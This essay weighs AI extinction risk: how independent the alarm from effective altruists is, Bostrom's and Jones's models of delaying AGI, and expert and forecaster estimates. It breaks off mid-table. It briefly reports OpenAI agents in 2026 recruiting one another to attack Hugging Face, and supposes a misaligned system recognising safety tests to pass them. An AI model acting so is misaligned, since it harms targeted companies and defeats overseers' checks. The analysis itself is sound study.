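Agreement between two communities should persuade an outsider more if they reached their views separately. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 10 percent, and thinks a careful community is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. One alarm should raise the estimate to 25 percent, and a second, fully independent alarm should raise it to 50 percent. If the second community took its view from the first, the estimate should stay at 25 percent.

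The second case is much closer to what happened. Both communities took much of their reasoning from Bostrom's writings. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which united the early groups, shared offices in Oxford with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* lists four founders of the Centre in 2012, including Ord, who also worked at Bostrom's institute.

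The two communities also shared their largest backer. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, dedicated billions to Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving (34th Street, 2026). Open Philanthropy produced some of the research that others cite to explain why AI risk deserves money. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes joining a team there in 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind the organisation's priorities, especially those about AI. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith eventually led the team, and Cotra wrote a report for it on when powerful AI might arrive.

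Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing its reasoning, so critics could challenge it. But a funder that hires people to examine its beliefs, and then pays for a field based on them, will tend to attract researchers who find those beliefs plausible, even if everyone involved is honest.

Surveys of effective altruists have the same problem. Only 5 percent of users in an EA Forum poll wanted to accelerate AI, but people who want AI to go faster have little reason to join a forum where most members disagree with them. The members are also similar in demographics and politics. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey 69 percent were male, 75 percent were white, 70 percent leaned left, and the average age was 32.

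A survey of effective altruists may miss some of the people most worried about AI and include others whom the movement's own advice persuaded. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, 80,000 Hours, which gives many newcomers career advice, has made helping AI go well its focus.

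The communities aren't a single bloc, though. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of effective altruism's harshest critics, recalls a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Soares and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that it says could escape human control. Yet many effective altruists work at Anthropic. People who agree that safety should come before speed can still disagree about whether to join the companies or stop them.

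Better evidence comes from people outside both communities. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Hinton and Bengio also had long careers in AI before they began warning about extinction, and both had professional reasons to think well of the technology they helped invent.

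These people could judge the argument independently, even though most of them had heard it from somebody else. Similarly, a mathematician who checks a colleague's proof adds evidence that it is correct. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence line by line, and LeCun heard the same argument and rejected it. Still, agreement from AI researchers with no stake in either movement should be stronger evidence than agreement between effective altruists and existential risk researchers, which counts for little more than one community's opinion.

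### Is the fear a marketing device?

The most common accusation is that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products, to distract people from more ordinary harms, or to get regulations that keep competitors out. Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, answers that the companies' leaders were worried before they started their companies. Amodei, who then had no job in the technology industry, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei said he worried about getting a growing number of AI organisations to cooperate on safety.

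Alexander also points to people who risked or gave up money to warn about AI. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have lost him about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

This is a convincing answer to the claim that companies invented the fear. They could still exploit it, since a sincere belief can also be good for business. The 2013 conversation also supports the critics on a different point, because it shows that the head of a leading AI company learned about this danger in the same small circle that produced the argument. His later warnings therefore don't add another independent source.

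### Does it crowd out present harms?

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, objects to how much attention AGI and superintelligence receive, but doesn't accuse anybody of lying. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take both long-term and short-term risks seriously, but they think this attention makes it harder to govern AI effectively and to establish who is responsible for what it does. AlgorithmWatch says in a related statement that longtermism and effective altruism get outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and its political allies, especially in the US administration.

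Later events count against the last part of this. By September 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism as a threat to American AI. Forlini quotes the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the ideology "dangerous". The administration wanted to avoid regulation, and effective altruists had become an obstacle.

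The complaint about attention is stronger. Money a donor gives to one cause can't go to the other, and research on superintelligence doesn't help somebody who loses a job or a benefit because of a faulty algorithm. But the two causes compete for money and talent more than they conflict over policy, because much of what AlgorithmWatch wants would also help with the larger danger. For example, rules that hold companies responsible for their systems' actions would cover both a biased hiring tool and an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

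### Would utilitarians let humanity go?

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. His *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that some of the people trying to make AI safe have a philosophy that could recommend human extinction. If only total wellbeing counts, and AI systems could be happier and far more numerous than people, a consistent utilitarian might risk humanity's survival to create them. Hendrycks therefore thinks people should distinguish the risk to humans from existential risk in general, which a universe full of happy machines might avoid even if humans died out.

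Hendrycks describes a possible case in which voters decide to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians at an AI company think this sacrifices an enormous amount of future wellbeing, so they release systems that can take control. Hendrycks cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". He also cites Davidson, who wrote that a takeover by a human might be worse than one by AI, but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

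Hendrycks's evidence that such people are common is thin. He relies on an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks also says that perhaps none of the influential people he names would endorse extinction.

Hendrycks and Barnett both point out that a philosophy that counts all wellbeing equally gives no special protection to humans. Barnett uses this to argue that longtermists have less reason to slow AI, and Hendrycks uses it to argue that utilitarians shouldn't be guiding AI at all. Effective altruists can partly answer both by saying that a misaligned AI would probably not maximise anyone's wellbeing, including its own. That answer would be less useful if developers solved alignment, because they could then choose what values to give AI,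 and a disagreement about whether humans should stay in charge would have practical consequences.

Hendrycks suggests weighting concern for others by how closely connected one is to them, a view he calls Eigenism. This would protect humanity, but it could also excuse a lot of prejudice, because people often feel closest to those of their own nation or religion. A simpler safeguard is to deny any company's staff, whatever their philosophy, the power to make such a decision for everyone else.

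### Who gets rich?

Hendrycks also describes personal ties between the movement and the industry. In 2016 Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president. Hendrycks says effective altruists hold leading positions on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind too. Williams (2026) concludes in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and that humanists should lead instead.

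The financial ties grew much larger on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes new millionaires and billionaires at the company who are effective altruists or sympathetic to them. Torres expects billions of dollars to flow to the movement as a result. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects that effective altruists increasingly fund one another.

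This is a serious conflict of interest, but it probably doesn't bias people towards exaggerating the danger. Shares in an AI company are worth more if it can keep building and selling more capable models, so employees and the charities they support stand to lose from a long pause. This gives them a financial reason to believe that a careful company can build AGI safely, or that a mild slowdown would be enough. Outsiders should be more suspicious of those reassurances than of the warnings that come with them.

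## What would delay cost people alive today?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 percent of the eight billion people alive. If AGI would have prevented all those deaths, and we count only deaths, delaying it by a year would save more lives on average than it lost only if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

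By this measure, Barnett is right to reject a ten-year delay that lowers the danger by only one percentage point, because ten years would have to lower it by about eight. But if the danger is 25 percent and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it, the first year of delay lowers the danger by 2.5 points, about three times the reduction needed to justify it.

The case for delay can be stronger if we count years of life lost instead of deaths. If AGI cured today's diseases but didn't stop ageing, the people it saved might live ten more years on average, so a year's delay would lose 620 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years in total. The delay would therefore break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only 0.2 percentage points. The case for hurrying is much stronger if AGI would stop ageing, which Bostrom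 assumes in his 2026 paper.

### From 40 years to 1,400

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and anyone who kept that rate for good would live another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could do this for everyone. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching when

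(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the threshold would fall to 33 percent. If life were also twice as good afterwards, the threshold would rise to 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure is startling mainly because it compares launching AGI with never launching it. Hardly anyone in this debate wants never to launch, and even MIRI wants development to stop only until somebody solves alignment. The more useful question is how much a delay would reduce the risk, and most of Bostrom's paper is about that.

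### How long should people wait?

In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the launch danger each year. Meanwhile people die at a constant 2.5 percent a year, the rate that gives a life expectancy of 40 years. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as, roughly,

yearly fall in launch danger > 2.5% × (1 − launch danger)

Bostrom's rule has the same form as Binder's, but it uses the chance that an average person dies instead of the chance that something else destroys humanity, so it recommends a much shorter wait. If the danger of launching starts at 25 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Binder's rule recommends waiting roughly 30 years. Bostrom's recommends waiting about three, when the danger would still be 19 percent.

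Bostrom then adds three refinements. Each future year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, life after superintelligence is twice as good, and people are somewhat risk-averse, so extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom gives these waiting times:

| Share of danger removed each year | Danger now 5% | Danger now 20% | Danger now 50% | Danger now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
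| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years |
| 10% | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety research is slow but not useless. If research is fast, people soon have little left to gain by waiting. If it achieves almost nothing, they might as well launch AGI while they are alive to benefit, unless the danger is very high.

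The refinements to the basic model partly cancel out. If launching now carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, the basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years. Discounting raises this to 11.3 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. Also assuming a better life after launch lowers it to 6.7, and adding risk aversion raises it to 8.4. Launching after 8.4 years would still carry about a one-in-five risk of extinction.

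The basic model also overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. A death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year, about three times the real number, because most people are young and won't die for decades. With the real rate of about 0.8 percent, the wait in the same example would rise from 9.4 years to about 20. The right answer is somewhere between the two, since people alive today would grow older during the wait.

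People's interests also conflict in ways an average doesn't show. If safety research removes a tenth of the danger each year, then under the basic rule someone with five years left to live should accept a launch danger of about 65 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

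Bostrom thinks the objection that a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Why pause at the end?

Bostrom favors developing AGI quickly and then pausing once it exists, because he expects safety research to work best at that point. Researchers could then test the AGI itself, instead of only weaker systems, and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year, and slower progress after that.

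Suppose the danger is 40 percent when AGI arrives, and the first year of work on it removes 70 percent of that danger. A one-year pause would then lower the danger by 28 points, while the deaths during that year would count for about 2 points. If each later year removes only a tenth of the remaining danger, a second year would lower it by 1.2 points while the deaths would count for 2.2, so it would be better to launch after the first year. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth hurrying to AGI to reach this productive period of work sooner.

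This reasoning assumes that a finished system is fairly safe until somebody launches it. In Gan's model, merely having the final system is the most dangerous part of the takeoff, so early pauses usually help more. The incidents of 2026 support Gan on this point, because OpenAI was testing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, but a misaligned system that recognised the tests could pass them all.

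A late pause would also be hard to time. Clark, an Anthropic employee, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause by giving up some of its lead, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He acknowledges that the lead is only a few months, so this pause would probably be too short to use much of the productive period he describes.

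He is warier of pauses that governments impose. Such pauses could push the work into secret or military programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that hurrying is safer.

### How much danger is wealth worth?

People who wait for AGI also wait for any wealth it would bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much danger that wealth could justify. In a simple example, he supposes that AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. By this reasoning, they should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly chance of extinction. The multiple rises as people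 get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less.

How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years. Income would then be 55 times higher, and the total chance of extinction would be one in three. If extra money loses its value faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. But if the yearly danger is 2 percent instead of 1, the multiple of six is too high, and nobody should switch the AI on under either assumption about money.

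Longer life changes these answers far more than greater wealth does. Jones also considers a single gamble at the start, taken by people who soon get little benefit from extra money. They would accept a 5 percent chance of extinction for growth of 10 percent a year, and only 7 percent for infinite wealth, because even infinite wealth adds a limited amount to a life of ordinary length. If AI brought the faster growth and also halved death rates, so that people lived to 200 instead of 100, they would accept 29 percent, because the second hundred years could be worth as much as the first.

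Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in a forum post that borrows Jones's title, includes both this possibility and the ordinary economic growth that people would enjoy without AI. Ordinary growth makes the risk of running AI less worth taking. In one case it cuts the time that people should run the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his examples the pause is slightly harmful overall, losing around 0.4 percent of the future's value. In the others it gains up to 3.3 percent.

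Jones's later work shows that concern for people alive today can justify a great deal of safety research even where it doesn't justify a long delay. The US government generally values preventing one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. But Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best amount was zero in about a third of Jones's simulations, because the danger was negligible or the spending wouldn't have reduced it.

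### Would people really live that long?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing, or whether everyone would receive the treatment if it did. A smaller benefit would justify a much longer wait. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the optimal wait in Bostrom's basic model would rise from 9.4 years to about 20, assuming the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the optimal wait would rise from eight months to almost 11 years.

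Delay would also do less harm to people alive today if medicine could advance without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. Researchers could still use existing models to look for one if development of the most advanced AI slowed. But Barnett points out that medical progress also needs factories and supply chains, which suggests that a breakthrough would take time.

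### Who agreed to the operation?

Häggström doubts that people want anything like this gamble. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he expects that most would find the question absurd, and wouldn't answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. Bostrom allows for only a little risk aversion. At the level he uses in his main tables, a person would accept a 40 percent chance of dying today to double the value of the rest of their life. Few people would accept that trade unless they were already very ill.

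Patients also decide for themselves whether to have surgery, whereas a launch would expose everyone to the risk at once. Häggström thinks a launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that analysis can help whoever decides. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate".

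That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to act on the result. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs designing AI, who are closest to the decision, may tolerate more risk than the average person.

### What about everyone who comes later?

Bostrom counts a 20 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Jones does the same, but notes that many people think extinction is worse. One reason is that if four-fifths of people survive, they can have descendants.

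Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the statement about future generations a "deniability clause" and says the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. One commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

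Someone can reject Bostrom's answer without accepting the enormous numbers in *Astronomical Waste*. Suppose all future generations together matter only as much as the people alive today, and a delay of a few years does those future generations no harm. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait in the basic model then rises from 9.4 years to about 17, and the danger at launch falls from 19 percent to about 8 percent.

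## How likely is extinction, and can the estimates be trusted?

How long people should wait to build AGI depends heavily on how dangerous it would be to launch it now, but nobody can measure that risk directly. People estimate it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to disaster, polling AI researchers, or holding forecasting contests, and their estimates range from well under 1 percent to over 90 percent. Some of the best-known figures are older than ChatGPT, and most of them include outcomes other than extinction.

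### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that misaligned AI would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split this scenario into steps, gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
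| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The first two steps in his argument also look much more likely than they did in 2021, since companies are competing to sell AI agents that carry out long tasks. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives an estimate of about 10 percent.

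Carlsmith himself says his estimates are unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

Yudkowsky has criticised this kind of calculation as the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps pushes the answer down. Ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to about 35 percent. Each estimate should also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which people find hard to imagine properly. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, then alignment has turned out to be hard and people have ignored the warnings, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. A catastrophe could also happen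 without one of the steps.

Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to the longer version. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, thinks multiplying average probabilities can make the danger look too large. For example, an argument might have three steps, each equally likely to have a 90 percent or a 1 percent chance. The average for each step is 45.5 percent, and the averages multiply to 9.4 percent. But in seven of the eight equally likely combinations, at least one step has a 1 percent chance, so the overall danger is below 1 percent. In the eighth, it is about 73 percent. Bates's best estimate for a catastrophe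 from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 percent.

The average is still the better guide for deciding how much to spend on protection, because it includes the one terrible case. Bates's point is a good reason to find out which case is real.

Carlsmith's calculation is more useful for locating disagreements than for its final figure. Someone who treats the first two steps as certain, puts the next three at 90 percent each, and keeps Carlsmith's figure for the last gets 69 percent. Most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the pessimists at MIRI is therefore about how hard alignment is and whether people would correct failures in time.

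### Asking AI researchers

Another well-known estimate comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about one in ten over the following hundred years. The figure was Ord's overall judgment after years of work on the subject.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed a much larger group for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, replied. The median respondent estimated a 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers.

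The researchers put slightly different versions of the question to other groups of respondents. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5 percent. Asking about the same outcomes from "human inability to control" AI raised it to 10 percent, which is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause them. The groups' answers can't all be right, even though no individual respondent contradicted themselves.

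Wording affected the dates even more. Respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give it the same chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates put the risk of extinction from AI at about 5 percent when asked one way. Others, who saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning before giving odds, put it at about 1 in 15 million.

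Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply to the survey. AI Impacts, which runs it, answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it doesn't make the estimate any better informed, since these respondents said the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

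Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates when nobody controls for it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience at a talk on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began. AI researchers who were asked a similar question gave a mean estimate of 16.2 percent.

Most researchers did not favor slowing AI down, despite an estimated 5 percent chance of disaster. Grace and colleagues asked them what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster. They answered three years ago, when they hadn't seen AI agents attack real companies. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites suggests slightly more worry. More than half of its respondents put the chance of extinction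 or disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, compared with 41 to 51 percent in 2023, depending on the wording.

### Experts against forecasters

AI researchers have no special skill at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to compare experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. From June to October, the 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

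In the AI results that Hadshar wrote up with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13 percent and 12 percent. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

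The Forecasting Research Institute then arranged a further discussion between a group of sceptics and a group of worried experts. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 began about 20 percentage points apart and barely moved. The institute also looked for short-term questions whose answers might bring the groups together, but it expected one of the best to close the gap by only about one point. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. Sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do great harm and how severe the harm would be, not about whether it could happen.

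By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent.

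Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both expected too much of green technology. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly, so the results don't show that the experts are right about extinction. They do undermine any low estimate that depends on slow progress. Superforecasters had given a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and their expectation of slow progress may partly explain their confidence that extinction was unlikely.

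The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 1 percent chance of this by 2050 and a 2 percent chance by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 5 and 10 percent.

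This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring the danger of speed. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything so deadly happened. But AI might never become as capable in the slow scenario, so part of the fivefold difference may come from AI's capabilities rather than the speed of progress.

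### Which of these figures are about extinction?

People often quote these estimates side by side, as if they answered one question.

| Who | When | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | About 2120 | 10% |
| Carlsmith | 2021, revised 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, then over 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
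| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% or 10% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity killed | 2100 | 10% |

Only the tournament's participants estimated the chance of extinction by itself, and they did so in 2022. The tournament's AI experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10 percent estimate for such a catastrophe would imply about a 2.5 percent chance of extinction by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. This rough update is a guess based on other guesses, but it is far below the safety leaders' 25 percent.

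AI Impacts concedes that its survey has the same problem. It doesn't know how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction, and written comments suggest that many respondents had something else in mind. The 75 percent that the AI Futures Project used as an example is even further from an estimate of extinction, because in Gan's version it means an irreversible loss of control.

### What do the two sides disagree about?

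For *Why They Disagree*, three business-school researchers used AI models to pick out the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

About 40 percent of these were about causes, such as whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Another 26 percent were forecasts, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. A further 19 percent were about present facts, and 11 percent were about values. Optimists tended to see AI as a designed product whose makers can anticipate its behaviour, while pessimists tended to see it as something whose abilities and failures emerge in ways that surprise its makers.

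Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample, and people often leave their values unspoken, although the researchers tried to recover unstated premises. Still, the result fits the institute's discussions, where participants also disagreed more about what would happen than about morality. Values matter much more to the question of how long to wait. Two people who agree on the danger can differ by decades because only one of them counts future generations.

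Disputes about causes should be easier to settle than disputes about values, because researchers can test claims about causes. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about causes. OpenAI's agents recruited one another for an attack, though nobody designed them to, which supports the pessimists' picture of how AI behaves. But people noticed and stopped the agents, as the optimists would expect.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

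In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these estimates. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from records of similar drivers. Scientists have never observed a giant asteroid impact, but they can estimate the danger because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates of extinction from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there are no similar past cases and no tested theory to base them on.

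A forecaster's good record doesn't make these estimates much more trustworthy either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1 percent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. Under the same method, the penalty for calling something impossible is unlimited if it then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to give a higher estimate.

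They also think that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would push the estimates up. Officials may not know how to interpret a percentage. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that lets companies build AI as fast as they like is betting that the danger is small, whether or not it states a probability. Informed guesses by thousands of researchers may be poor evidence, but they are probably better than the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision.

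Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 5 percent as a measurement, or the gap between 3 percent and 0.38 percent as a real difference in knowledge. Their argument applies equally to MIRI's "upward of 90%" and to claims that the danger is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader of the essay pointed out, the same uncertainty applies to that claim, which is also a forecast about an event with no precedent. In a footnote, they set aside the ways in which the estimates might be too low, on the principle that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for ordinary products, but it is harder to apply when the people building the product may be imposing a risk of death on everyone else.

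How much the estimates matter depends on what a policy would sacrifice. Suppose AGI would prevent every death, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the extinction risk. Counting only the deaths of people alive today, a one-year delay would then save lives on balance if the risk is above about 8 percent. The tournament experts' 3 percent and the rough 2.5 percent for the 2026 panel are below that threshold, while many pessimists' estimates are far above it. The threshold is lower if AGI would save fewer lives or if future generations count, so even the low estimates don't rule out a delay.

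Governments don't need a precise estimate of the risk to justify cheaper measures. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to choose policies that would help even if the danger turned out to be negligible, and better security at AI companies would be one such policy. The reader who objected to their forecast suggested that these policies should also be good enough if the danger turns out to be high.

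## How much slower should AI development go?

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't pause quickly. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter, as did tens of thousands of other people.

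No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. The proposal also set a minimum length for the pause but no clear test for ending it, so even if the companies had agreed, they could have waited six months, learned little and started again.

By late 2026, many more people wanted to slow AI development, including some who ran AI companies. They still disagreed about what should stop and for how long.

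| Who | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
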